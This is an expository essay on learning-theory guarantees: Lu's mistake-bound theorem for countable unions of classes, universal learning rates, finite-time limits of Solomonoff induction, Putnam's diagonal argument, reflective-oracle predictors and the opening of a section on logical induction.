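| $H_{1000}$ | 70,006 | 139,321 | 71,388 |

The weights $2^{-n}$ are slightly better for $H_3$ and much worse for $H_{1000}$. No weighting can give every class the same weight, because infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if they shrink to zero. The term $\ln(1/w(n))$ therefore grows without limit.

Without realizability, the learner chooses the hypothesis with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty. Sterkenburg gives the penalty, up to a constant factor, as

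$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(H_n) + \ln(1/w(n)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The compression bound in the previous section is the case where each class adds one hypothesis $h$ with weight $2^{-L(h)}$. Sterkenburg proves that a learner that only minimizes the training error cannot nonuniformly learn any class with infinite VC dimension.

Some classes, such as the class of all yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of inputs, are too large even for nonuniform learning. Suppose this class were a union of classes $H_n$ with finite VC dimensions $d_n$. We could then choose disjoint sets of inputs, with $d_n+1$ inputs in the set for $H_n$. Since $H_n$ can't produce every labeling of its set, we could pick one that it misses. A rule that agrees with all the picked labelings would belong to none of the classes $H_n$, which contradicts the assumption that their union contains every rule.

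### Lu's theorem

Lu proved a similar theorem for mistakes. When the true hypothesis is fixed in advance, some learner has a finite mistake bound for each hypothesis if and only if the hypothesis class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension.

Lu's theorem covers some uncountable classes, whereas earlier results, including those on Solomonoff induction, covered only countable ones. One such uncountable class has, for each real number $y$, a hypothesis that answers yes only to the input $y$. A learner that answers no until its first mistake can then identify $y$ as the input it got wrong, so it makes at most one mistake.

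Lu's algorithm runs a copy $A_n$ of Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm for each class $H_n$, and keeps a count $e_n$ of the mistakes that copy would have made so far. In each round, the learner

1. finds the $n$ with the smallest score $e_n + n$,
2. predicts whatever $A_n$ predicts, and
3. sees the right answer and adds 1 to the count of every copy that was wrong, including copies whose advice it did not use.

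Although there are infinitely many copies, the learner only has to compare finitely many in each round. The score of $A_1$ is $e_1 + 1$, and every copy numbered above $e_1 + 1$ has a higher score.

Suppose the truth is in $H_k$, which has Littlestone dimension $d_k$. Then $A_k$ makes at most $d_k$ mistakes, so its score never exceeds $B = d_k + k$. The learner always follows a copy with the lowest score, so it only follows copies whose score is at most $B$, all of which are among $A_1, \dots, A_B$. Every mistake of the learner is also a mistake of the copy it followed and raises that copy's score by 1. Each copy can therefore cause at most $B$ mistakes before its score exceeds $B$, so the learner makes at most $B^2 = (d_k+k)^2$ mistakes in total.

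A closer count roughly halves this bound. $A_n$ starts with a score of $n$, so it can cause at most $B-n+1$ mistakes, and summing these limits gives $B(B+1)/2$.

The square is not essential. The learner can instead take a weighted vote among the copies, as in Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm. Copy $A_n$ starts with weight $w(n)$, and the learner halves its weight whenever it is wrong. Each time the vote is wrong, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most 3/4 of what it was. The weight of $A_k$ never falls below $w(k)2^{-d_k}$. After $M$ mistakes, $(3/4)^M$ must therefore be at least $w(k)2^{-d_k}$, which gives

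$$M \le \frac{d_k + \log_2(1/w(k))}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.41\left(d_k + \log_2\frac{1}{w(k)}\right).$$

The table uses $w(n) = 1/(n(n+1))$ for the vote.

| Position $k$ | Dimension $d_k$ | $(d_k+k)^2$ | Closer count | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 25 | 15 | 13 |
| 3 | 100 | 10,609 | 5,356 | 249 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1,004,004 | 502,503 | 52 |

A late position is much cheaper with the vote, but its cost still has no upper limit over all positions.

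The user also decides how to divide the class. Lu points out that a finer division lowers the dimensions $d_n$ but pushes some hypotheses to later positions. One example is the set of 1,024 sequences that each switch from 0 to 1 on a different day from 1 to 1,024. As a single class in position 1, they have dimension 10, and the closer count limits the mistakes to 66 for each sequence. If each sequence is its own class, with dimension 0, the limit is 1 mistake for the first sequence and 524,800 for the last.

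For the converse, suppose some learner has a mistake bound $m(h)$ for every $h$. Let $H_n$ be the class of all hypotheses with $m(h) = n$. The same learner makes at most $n$ mistakes on every member of $H_n$, so $H_n$ has Littlestone dimension at most $n$. The whole hypothesis class is the union of the classes $H_n$, one for each whole number $n$.

Lu shows that the same classes are learnable if nature draws the inputs independently from an unknown distribution and the bound $m(h)$ only has to hold with probability 1. If some sequence of inputs forces more than $m(h)$ mistakes by some finite time, a distribution that gives every input in that sequence a positive probability has a positive chance of producing the same inputs up to that time, so the bound doesn't hold with probability 1.

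### When only an eventual guarantee is possible

Thresholds at rational numbers satisfy Lu's condition because they are countable. Thresholds at all real numbers do not, and no learner has even an eventual guarantee for them. The adversary from the previous section can shrink the remaining range so that it closes in on a single real number, which is a threshold consistent with every answer. If the learner is deterministic, the adversary can work out this threshold in advance and fix it as the truth. This argument fails for rational thresholds because the range may close in on an irrational number, which is not in the class.

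The secret real number from the first section lies between these cases. Questions about finite sets allow an eventual guarantee, but no bound for each number. Lu's first paper left open which classes have an eventual guarantee when nature must fix the truth in advance. *An Order-Theoretic Characterization of Consistent Inductive Inference* (Lu, 2026) answers this question. OpenAI's GPT models helped to develop the proof, which also has a version for the proof checker Lean.

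An eventual guarantee again depends on an order, this time an order of evidence. Call any finite set of labeled examples that fits some hypothesis a record, and, given an order on all records, call the earliest subset of a record its key. An eventual guarantee is possible exactly when the records can be arranged in an order that meets two conditions. First, records that label the same input differently must have different keys. The learner can then combine all records with the same key into one rule and use it to predict. Second, for each hypothesis, no infinite sequence of records that fit it may move earlier in the order at every step. New examples can only move the key earlier, and every mistake forces it to move, so the learner must eventually stop making mistakes. The two conditions don't limit how many times the key can move.

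This gap between eventual guarantees and per-hypothesis bounds disappears if the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for finite strings of text. If a deterministic learner with an eventual guarantee receives all the inputs in a fixed order, it is wrong in finitely many rounds, and those rounds determine all the labels and hence the true hypothesis. There are countably many finite sets of rounds, so the class is countable and Lu's theorem gives a bound for each hypothesis.

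A class can have a learner with an eventual guarantee but no computable learner with one. Kalociński and Steifer (2025), in *Computable universal online learning*, construct such a class, whose members a program can list, for the game in which the adversary does not have to commit to a hypothesis. If a program can list a class with finite Littlestone dimension, however, some computable learner has a uniform bound for that class.

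The example is difficult because an adversary that hasn't committed to a hypothesis can follow an uncomputable rule, as long as every finite part of the rule matches some hypothesis. If the truth is a fixed hypothesis on the list, a program can predict with the first listed hypothesis that fits all answers so far. The program makes at most $k-1$ mistakes if the truth is in position $k$.

### When no hypothesis is right

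Lu's condition also decides what a learner can achieve in the agnostic setting. The measure is regret, which here means the learner's mistakes minus those of a given hypothesis. If the class is a countable union of classes $H_n$ with Littlestone dimensions $d_n$, a randomized learner can keep its expected regret against any hypothesis in $H_n$ after $T$ rounds to the order of

$$\left(\sqrt{d_n} + \log n\right)\sqrt{T},$$

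apart from further logarithmic factors. The regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, although the total keeps growing.

Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds is unavoidable even with two hypotheses. If one always predicts 0, the other always predicts 1, and coin tosses decide the labels, then every learner is wrong half the time on average. The hypothesis that happens to do better makes about $0.4\sqrt{T}$ fewer mistakes than the learner on average, which is about 40 after 10,000 rounds and 400 after a million.

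If the class is not such a union, Lu shows that no learner can keep its regret to $m(h)\,T^{1-\epsilon}$ for any $\epsilon > 0$, even when the factor $m(h)$ may depend on the hypothesis. If a learner could, then grouping the hypotheses by $m(h)$ as before would give at least one group with infinite Littlestone dimension, which shatters trees of every depth. On a random path through a deep enough tree, the learner is wrong half the time while some hypothesis in that group is never wrong, so the learner's regret exceeds the supposed bound.

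### Learning curves for a fixed distribution

Bousquet and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee, a learning rate whose constants may depend on the distribution that generates the data. For every class with at least three hypotheses, the best achievable rate is either exponential or $1/n$, or else the class requires arbitrarily slow rates. In the last case, for any learner and any rate, however slow, some distribution makes the error exceed that rate at infinitely many sample sizes $n$.

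The PAC rate for the same class can be quite different, because it measures error on the worst distribution for each sample size. Suppose the only uncertainty is the label of one rare input, which has probability $p$. A learner that guesses wrongly until it sees this input has an expected error of $p(1-p)^n$ after $n$ examples. With $p = 0.01$, the error falls exponentially, from 0.0037 after 100 examples to 0.0000004 after 1,000. But the worst $p$ for 1,000 examples is about 0.001, which gives an error of 0.00037. The worst $p$ for 100 examples is about 0.01, so the worst-case error falls only tenfold, in line with a rate of $1/n$.

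Bousquet and colleagues argue that the PAC rate is too pessimistic, since in practice the source of data stays fixed while people collect more data. Researchers measure a learning curve for one distribution. But the user doesn't know $p$, and so can't calculate a sample size from the exponential formula.

Further examples show how much the guarantees differ. In the third row, the inputs form separate blocks of sizes 1, 2, 3, ..., and each hypothesis labels some subset of a single block positive and all other inputs negative.

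| Class | PAC rate | Rate for each distribution | Mistakes on each hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds at whole numbers, on whole-number inputs | $1/n$ | exponential | bounded |
| Thresholds at real numbers | $1/n$ | $1/n$ | can be infinite |
| Subsets of one block | none | exponential | bounded |
| Secret real number | none | exponential | finite but unbounded |
| Sequences with finitely many 1s | none | arbitrarily slow | bounded |
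| All sequences of 0s and 1s | none | arbitrarily slow | can be infinite |

Whether the rate is exponential depends on whether the class shatters an infinitely deep Littlestone tree. Mistake bounds also depend on Littlestone trees, but not on this condition alone. Thresholds at whole numbers shatter trees of every finite depth but none of infinite depth. Once the adversary has said that the threshold is at most 50, only finitely many candidates remain, so that branch must end.

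If the class shatters no infinite tree, some learner makes finitely many mistakes even against an uncommitted adversary. On random data, its rule is therefore likely to be perfect after some number of examples $b$ that depends on the distribution. Bousquet and colleagues split the sample into batches, train on each one and combine the resulting rules by a vote. The chance that most batches of size $b$ produce a faulty rule falls exponentially with the number of batches. If the class does shatter an infinite tree, the error falls at rate $1/n$, unless the class also shatters an infinite tree whose questions cover more and more inputs at once. In that case, the rate is arbitrarily slow.

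In the row for finitely many 1s, the class has a bound for each hypothesis but still requires arbitrarily slow rates, because Bousquet and colleagues use a looser definition of realizability. Their definition allows a distribution that labels every even number 1, since sequences with finitely many 1s can match those labels with arbitrarily small error. The true labeling is then outside the class, so the bounds for the class's members don't apply.

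### Few mistakes without identification

A learner can make very few mistakes and still be far from identifying the truth, as in the example from Yang and colleagues in which exactly one input has label 1. They show that, on a countable set of inputs, every finite class has finite Littlestone dimension and every class with finite Littlestone dimension is countable, but neither converse holds. Identifying every target by a common level of evidence requires a finite class, while a level that may depend on the target requires only a countable one. A uniform mistake bound requires finite Littlestone dimension, which is strictly between these two conditions, because the bound limits how many mistakes the learner can make but not how long they can take to occur.

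A learner can also identify the truth without evidence for it. Yang and colleagues add the rule that labels everything 0 to the same class. One learner lists this rule first and always outputs the first rule on its list that fits the data. If the all-zero rule is true, this learner is right from the start, although infinitely many other rules always still fit. If the all-zero rule is instead in position 100, after the rules whose single 1 is at input 1, 2, ..., 99, and the inputs arrive in order, the learner needs 99 examples to reach the right answer. The class, the truth and the data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the order of the list.

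### Who chooses the order?

The theorems about unions hold for any suitable list or weighting, so they don't determine which one to use. Moving a hypothesis from position 1,000 to position 1 doesn't change the eventual guarantee, but it can change how many examples the learner needs or how many mistakes it makes. Solomonoff's prior, which gives shorter programs more weight, is one choice of weighting, and the order of a logical inductor's traders plays a similar role.

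Sterkenburg argues that learning theory cannot justify any particular choice, because each comes with its own guarantees. One example compares a single class of quadratic curves with a division that treats straight lines separately and gives each part weight 1/2. He takes the VC dimension of the lines to be one lower than that of the quadratic curves. The division then lowers the sum under the root of the penalty by about 0.31 if the learner picks a line, and raises it by about 0.69 if the learner picks any other curve. Which of these happens depends on the unknown distribution. Description length does not settle the choice either, because it depends on the language used for the descriptions.

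The user must also fix the order before seeing the data. Otherwise the user could always find a complicated rule that fits the sample perfectly, put it first and claim a narrow margin for it. The union bound would not support that claim, because the rule's share of the failure probability would depend on the sample.

The philosopher John Norton holds that a preference for simple hypotheses is justified only to the extent that background facts make them likely in a given field. Sterkenburg disagrees, arguing that the guarantees of structural risk minimization hold whether or not the truth is simple, and that a learner needs some such preference to get them. This seems to be a good reason to order the hypotheses, but it gives no reason to expect the truth early in the order, and the size of the bound depends on how early it comes. For a sequence that switches on day 1,000, with questions in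 any order, the weighted vote above makes at most 48 mistakes if the hypotheses come in order of $k$. If the user had put a million other hypotheses first, the limit would be 96.

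## What does Solomonoff induction promise at a finite time?

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, predicts a sequence by mixing the predictions of all computer programs, with more weight on shorter ones. If some program describes the true source of the sequence, the predictor's total error over the infinite future has a finite bound proportional to the length of that program, but the theorem doesn't establish when the errors will happen.

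### Dominance

The universal mixture $M(x)$ is the probability that a universal computer, which can run any program, prints output starting with the string $x$ when it is fed random bits from a fair coin. The coin flips produce any particular 20-bit program with probability $2^{-20}$, so strings that a short program can print get much more probability than others of the same length. After seeing $x$, the predictor assigns probability $M(xa)/M(x)$ to the next symbol being $a$.

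Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, also describes the mixture as a weighted sum over hypotheses:

$$M(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Here $\nu(x)$ is the probability under hypothesis $\nu$ that a sequence starts with $x$, and $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$. The weights sum to at most 1, as in a weighted union bound. The two definitions agree up to a constant factor, so the bounds below hold exactly for the sum and with an added constant for the coin-toss version.

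Some hypotheses in the sum are defective. Their programs may stop printing, so their probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. The sum has to include them because no program can list all the computable probability distributions without also listing defective ones.

If we drop every term of the sum except the one for the true hypothesis $\mu$, we get

$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

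Dominance means that the mixture assigns every history at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that the true hypothesis $\mu$ assigns it. If $K(\mu)$ is 10 bits and the true hypothesis assigns some history a probability of one in a million, the mixture assigns it at least about one in a billion. This factor of 1,024 does not grow with the length of the history.

### From dominance to total error

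Let the sequence consist of 0s and 1s, and write $x_{1:n}$ for its first $n$ symbols. Taking logarithms of the dominance inequality gives

$$\ln\frac{\mu(x_{1:n})}{M(x_{1:n})} \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, each given the symbols before it. The logarithm on the left is therefore a sum with one term per step. If we average the term for step $t$ over the next symbol, using the true probabilities, we get the relative entropy

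$$d_t = \sum_{a}\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\,\ln\frac{\mu(a\mid x_{<t})}{M(a\mid x_{<t})}.$$

The quantity $d_t$ measures how far the mixture's prediction at step $t$ is from the true probabilities, and it is never negative. The expected sum of $d_t$ over the first $n$ steps is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ for every $n$, so the expected sum over all steps has the same bound.

Pinsker's inequality turns relative entropies into ordinary gaps. If $g_t$ is the difference between the mixture's probability of a 1 and the true probability, then $d_t \ge 2g_t^2$. (Any probability that the mixture loses to defective hypotheses only makes $d_t$ larger.) So

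$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} g_t^2 \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Suppose the shortest program for the truth takes 1,000 bits, about the length of 125 characters of plain text. The expected total of the squared gaps is then at most about 347. Every step with a gap above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to that total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 34,700. The limit is about 1,386 for gaps above 0.5 and about 3.5 million for gaps above 0.01.

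These limits hold in expectation, so an unlucky run could be worse. The simplest argument, Markov's inequality, shows only that with probability at least 99.9 percent, at most 34.7 million steps have a gap above 0.1. *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a much sharper bound, which implies that there are at most about 70,700 such steps with probability 99.9 percent. This bound applies to a version of the mixture rescaled so that its predictions add up to 1.

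If the truth is a single fixed sequence, the bound no longer involves an average. Whenever the mixture gives the actual next symbol a probability of 1/2 or less, its probability for the whole history falls by at least half. That probability never falls below $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the complexity of the sequence, so this can happen at most $K$ times. Jan Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states this as a mistake bound of $K$ for every computable sequence.

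A finite total also gives a rate for the average error. With $K = 1{,}000$, the expected average of the squared gaps over the first million steps is at most 0.00035. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, applies the same idea to data sets of many separate sequences. The total excess error is at most the complexity of the process that generated the data set, so the average per sequence goes to zero as the data set grows. But the average over a million steps can be low even if the gap on the last step is almost 1.

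### No date for the errors

Solomonoff's theorem bounds the total error separately for each hypothesis. As in the switch example, no single time limit on the errors can hold for every computable sequence, because two such sequences may first differ arbitrarily late. No single limit on the number of errors can hold for all of them either, since they include every sequence with finitely many 1s.

Solomonoff induction can make errors late, even on a sequence of low complexity. For example, a short program can print 0 for the first $10^{100}$ days and 1 from then on. By the day of the switch, the mixture assigns a probability close to 1 to another 0.

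Suppose a user knew that $K$ was at most 1,000. The class would then be finite, and the limit of 347 on total expected error would hold for all of it. For the fixed sequences in this class, there would also be a last day with a gap above 0.1. However, no program can calculate such a day from the limit on $K$ in general, because the latest switch day that an $n$-bit program can specify grows faster with $n$ than any computable function.

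### Unknown complexity and the choice of machine

No program can compute $K$. Finding a program for a hypothesis gives an upper limit on $K$, but to show that no shorter one exists, we would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of them run forever without our being able to tell. The theorem still holds when $K$ is unknown, and anyone with a specific hypothesis can use the length of its program instead. A forecasting model of 8,000 bits would give a total of at most 2,773 if the model is true.

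The complexity also depends on the universal computer. By the invariance theorem, if computer $V$ can imitate computer $U$ after reading a fixed $c$-bit program, then complexities on $V$ are at most $c$ bits higher than on $U$. Since $c$ doesn't depend on the sequence, the total error is finite on either computer.

But $c$ can be arbitrarily large. Suppose $V$ prints only zeros unless its input starts with a million zeros, in which case it runs the rest of the input on $U$. $V$ is still universal, but a hypothesis that took 1,000 bits on $U$ now takes 1,001,000 bits, and the limit on total error rises from 347 to about 347,000. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes the choice of machine as a long-standing open question. For pure prediction, a bad choice adds only a finite number of errors, but it can do much more harm to an agent that acts, as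 a later section explains.

The usual reply, as in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, is that the constant has a reasonable size for reasonable machines. This is plausible for the programming languages people use, since an interpreter for one in another is usually not very long. But the reply needs an account of which machines are reasonable. One could require that the machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with short instructions, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, adds that for any given sequence, the complexities on two machines can differ by any amount. So the total error is finite whichever machine is chosen, but its size can depend greatly on the choice.

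### Mixing or picking one hypothesis

Instead of mixing hypotheses, a learner could pick the one that maximizes its weight times the probability it gives to the data. This is one form of the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Poland and Hutter argue in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* that many common methods approximate MDL, including training a neural network with a penalty that discourages overfitting.

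One alternative to the mixture compares, for each possible next symbol, the best single explanation of the data with that symbol added. If the true hypothesis has weight $w$, the upper bound on this method's total squared error is $1/w + \ln(1/w)$, while the mixture's is $\ln(1/w)$. With $w = 2^{-K}$, the first bound is of order $2^K$ and the second is of order $K$. For $K = 1{,}000$, the mixture's bound is about 693 if we sum the squared errors for both symbols, and the other bound has 302 digits.

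One of their examples shows where the difference comes from. The true sequence is 1 forever. Each of 1,023 false hypotheses predicts a switch from 1 to 0 on a different day, from day 1 to day 1,023. These and the true hypothesis all have equal weight. On each of the first 1,023 days, exactly one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0, and its weight equals that of any single hypothesis predicting a 1. The learner compares only the highest-weighted hypothesis for each symbol, so on each of those days it gives both symbols a probability of 1/2. The squared gaps between its probability of a 1 and the true probability add up to about 256.

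The mixture adds up the weights of the hypotheses on each side. On the first day, 1,023 hypotheses predict a 1 and only one predicts a 0, so the mixture's gap is 1/1,024. The gap grows as false hypotheses drop out, but the squared gaps add up to only about 0.64.

Predictions from a single chosen hypothesis still have a guarantee. Poland and Hutter (2005) prove in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* that these predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 and that their total error is finite. Mixing also often takes too much computation to carry out, according to *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*. But the same paper shows that the exponential bound is sharp in general. Someone who replaces the mixture with its best member therefore can't keep the mixture's error bound, and a limit of $2^{1000}$ errors is too large to be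 useful.

### Convergence with probability 1

Solomonoff's bound implies that the gaps between predicted and true probabilities shrink to zero with probability 1, because a sum of squares can be finite only if its terms shrink to zero. This allows exceptions with a combined probability of zero, including some sequences that look ordinary.

A sequence is Martin-Löf random for a source if it passes every effective statistical test for having come from that source, such as having the right long-run share of 1s. Hutter and Muchnik show that, for some universal mixtures, there is a Martin-Löf random sequence of fair coin tosses on which the predictions do not converge to 1/2. Such sequences together have probability 0, so they don't affect the bound on expected error. Convergence on every Martin-Löf random sequence is therefore a stronger claim than convergence with probability 1, and it doesn't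 follow from dominance.

Hutter and Muchnik also construct another mixture that does converge on all these sequences, although it no longer dominates every hypothesis in Solomonoff's class. As a step toward this result, they bound the total error of a related, incomputable mixture on each individual random sequence. That bound grows doubly exponentially with the complexity of the source, so it is far too large to be useful at any realistic time.

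In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem on the merging of opinions that gives convergence under a weaker condition. Suppose a predictor gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the truth. Then with probability 1, its forecasts of the entire future, not only of the next symbol, converge to the true probabilities. Sterkenburg uses this theorem to show that a mixture converges to each of its members. The theorem gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

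The theorem can hold even when the expected number of errors is infinite. Suppose the sequence is 0 until a random day and 1 from then on. The true probability that the switch comes on day $k$ is $1/(k(k+1))$, but the predictor assigns it $2^{-k}$. Both distributions give every day a positive probability, so the theorem applies, and after the switch both are certain that every later term is 1. Until then, the predictor assigns a probability of 1/2 to a switch each day, while the true probability on day $t$ is $1/(t+1)$. The gap is therefore at least 1/6 from day 2 until the switch, and the expected wait for the switch is infinite.

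Dominance would rule this out, because it requires the predictor's probability to be at least a fixed positive fraction of the true probability. In the example, the ratio of the true probability to the predictor's is $2^k/(k(k+1))$, which has no upper limit, so no such fraction exists. Solomonoff's bound depends on that fraction because its logarithm determines the limit on total error.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

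In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. In its simplest form, Putnam's argument shows that no computable predictor learns every computable sequence.

Take any predictor that a program can run. Build a sequence by asking the predictor for its probabilities each day and choosing the symbol that it considers less likely, or either one if there is a tie. The sequence is computable because the predictor is. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next symbol a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence. (If a program can only approximate the predictor's probabilities, the limit is slightly above 1/2.)

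The sequence is also only slightly more complex than the predictor. Suppose the predictor's program takes 10,000 bits, and the instructions for doing the opposite take another 200. The universal mixture then makes at most 10,200 mistakes on this sequence, while the predictor is wrong every day forever. So no program can run the universal mixture.

A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a whole string from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer. This doesn't work for the predictions, which are ratios of two such numbers. Sterkenburg gives a short proof. If a program could approximate the predictions from below, it could keep printing 1s until its lower bound on the mixture's probability of another 1 exceeded 1/2, then print a 0, and start again. The result would be a computable sequence on which the mixture is wrong infinitely often, which is impossible.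 A program can still produce estimates that converge to each prediction, but it can never determine how close they are.

The guarantee is weak in computing time as well as in the number of observations. Anyone who uses the mixture has to stop computing at some point and act on the current estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Sterkenburg concludes that every computable approximation loses the universal guarantee. A program can still keep a smaller guarantee by running a mixture of finitely many computable hypotheses, because the derivation of the total-error bound applies to each of them.

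*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that similar trouble arises before there are any data. The paper considers probabilities over all sentences in the language of arithmetic, so that an inductive logic could express scientific hypotheses. A natural rule makes the probability of "some number has this property" the limit, as $n$ grows, of the probability of "some number up to $n$ has it". Together with the usual laws of probability and certainty about what can be proved, this rule forces every true sentence of arithmetic to have probability 1 and every false one probability 0. Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic can't define its own truth, so no formula of arithmetic can define this probability function, and therefore no program can compute it.

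Mercier and colleagues then drop this rule and require only that provable sentences have probability 1 and that probabilities of incompatible sentences add up. Some functions that meet this weaker requirement are computable in the limit, but none is computable, and none can be approximated from one side only. Mercier and colleagues consider such a limit useless in practice. They point out that statisticians also rely on results about infinitely large samples, but those results often come with a rate of convergence, and this one does not. Their objection to using the probabilities themselves seems right to me, but it leaves room for methods that satisfy the laws of logic only gradually, such as the logical inductors of the next section.

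### What the optimality theorem justifies

The total-error bound assumes that the truth is computable, or at least in the mixture's class. Sterkenburg also discusses a theorem that makes no assumption about the truth. A predictor's loss on each symbol, in bits, is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. On every sequence and after any number of steps, the mixture's total loss is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than that of a member with weight $w$. If the best predictor in the mixture has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture never loses more than 1,000 bits more than it in total. As in the agnostic setting, both may still predict badly.

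The mixture does nearly as well as any method we could have used instead, but Sterkenburg argues, for a reason that goes back to Putnam, that this does not justify using it. If the methods we could use are the computable ones, the mixture is not among them, and extending the list to include it means also including predictors that nobody can run.

He is also sceptical that the theory supports Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Convergence follows from dominance, which holds for any mixture that gives positive weight to every hypothesis, whether or not it favours simple ones. The advice to treat Solomonoff induction as an ideal to approximate rules out very little, because every computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of universal machine and time limit.

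These arguments are convincing about convergence. At a finite time, the weights matter more because they set the size of the bound. This is still no reason to expect the truth to have a short program.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

Solomonoff's theorem has a further gap if the predictor is part of the world it predicts. The true hypothesis must then describe the predictor, whose predictions are not computable if it is the universal mixture. The world may therefore lie outside the mixture's class, in which case dominance no longer applies.

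Reflective oracles offer a way around this. A reflective oracle answers questions about how likely a program is to print a 1, even if that program consults the same oracle. For example, a program might query the oracle on whether the program itself will print a 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite. A fixed answer of "yes" or "no" would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 1/2, which makes its answer consistent. A mixture over programs with access to such an oracle can belong to the same class as those programs and dominate it.

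*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) applies this construction to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. If an agent's class contains the true description of the world, including the agent, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. Several such agents together converge to approximate equilibria, in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. The paper presents both results as limits. Deriving the prediction result from dominance would also bound the total prediction error in terms of the weight of the true world, but we could not tell from this bound when the agents come close to an equilibrium.

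Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proves explicit bounds for a predictor of this type. The bounds cover rules that describe only part of the world, such as "every even bit repeats the bit before it", which leaves the odd bits unrestricted. The reflective predictor learns this rule. Kusum reports an earlier result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that the ordinary universal mixture can fail to learn it if the odd bits are chosen to exploit its predictions.

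The proof compares the predictor with a copy that obeys the rule. Whenever the predictor's probability for the next bit falls outside the range the rule allows, the copy uses the nearest allowed value. With the oracle, a program can compute the copy from the predictor's forecasts, so the copy is in the class and the predictor dominates it. By the same steps as before, the expected sum of squared distances between the predictor's probabilities and the allowed range is at most $\frac{1}{2}(K + C)\ln 2$, where $K$ is the complexity of the rule and $C$ is a constant. If $K + C$ is 1,000 bits, the limit is again about 347.

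| Result | Source | Kind of guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Extra loss compared with any hypothesis computed from the predictor's forecasts | Kusum | total bound on every sequence |
| Distance from the range a rule allows for the next bit | Kusum | total bound, in expectation |
| The same for events over the next $m$ bits | Kusum | total bound, at least $m$ times as large |
| Learning rules that fix some bits or their probabilities | Kusum | limit, though a total bound follows from the second row |
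| Calibration | Kusum | limit on every sequence |
| Convergence to the true probabilities | Meulemans and colleagues | limit |
| Convergence to approximate equilibria | Meulemans and colleagues | limit |

Calibration means that about 70 percent of the bits to which the predictor gives a probability of about 70 percent of being 1 turn out to be 1s. Kusum states this only as a limit, but a step in the proof gives a bound for a finite number of predictions. For any small fraction $y$, the average error over $W$ such predictions is at most $y + A/(yW)$, where $A$ is a description length multiplied by $\ln 2$. With a description of 1,000 bits, $y = 0.01$ and ten million predictions, the average error is at most 0.017. To use this bound, one would need to know the description length, including its constants, and have access to an oracle that no program can compute.

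## What does logical induction promise, and could it promise more?

Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Unlike Solomonoff induction, it can run on an ordinary computer. Its pointwise guarantee is that no efficient betting strategy can win an unlimited amount from the probabilities while risking only a limited amount. The guarantee doesn't specify a limit on the winnings or a date by which the probabilities become accurate. For the original algorithm, the published proofs do imply a limit for each strategy. But no program can compute, for every provable statement, a date by which its probability is close to 1.

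### Prices, proofs and traders

Someone who knows a formula for π may still not know whether its 87,653rd digit is a 7. To find out, they need more computation rather than new observations. Probability theory can't represent this kind of doubt, because if a statement has probability 1, so must everything that follows from it. If the digit is a 7, that follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone certain of the axioms would have to be certain of the digit too. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker requirement, framed in terms of a market.

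On each day $n$, a program sets a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for every sentence $\phi$. A share of $\phi$ is worth one dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents corresponds to a probability of 10 percent. The program must buy and sell shares at these prices.

A deductive process is a program that adds finitely many proved sentences to a list each day. In the standard example, the list for day $n$ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, that has a proof of at most $n$ characters. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day $n$ if it makes every sentence on that day's list true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Many plausible worlds contain contradictions that the deductive process has not yet exposed.

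A trader is a betting strategy that produces orders for each day $n$ in time polynomial in $n$. The orders may depend on all prices so far, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't cause a sudden change in an order. Without this condition, some sentences would have no safe price. For example, a sentence could be true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys below 50 cents and sells otherwise would profit at any price. If its orders have to change gradually as the price rises, then at some price it neither buys nor sells.

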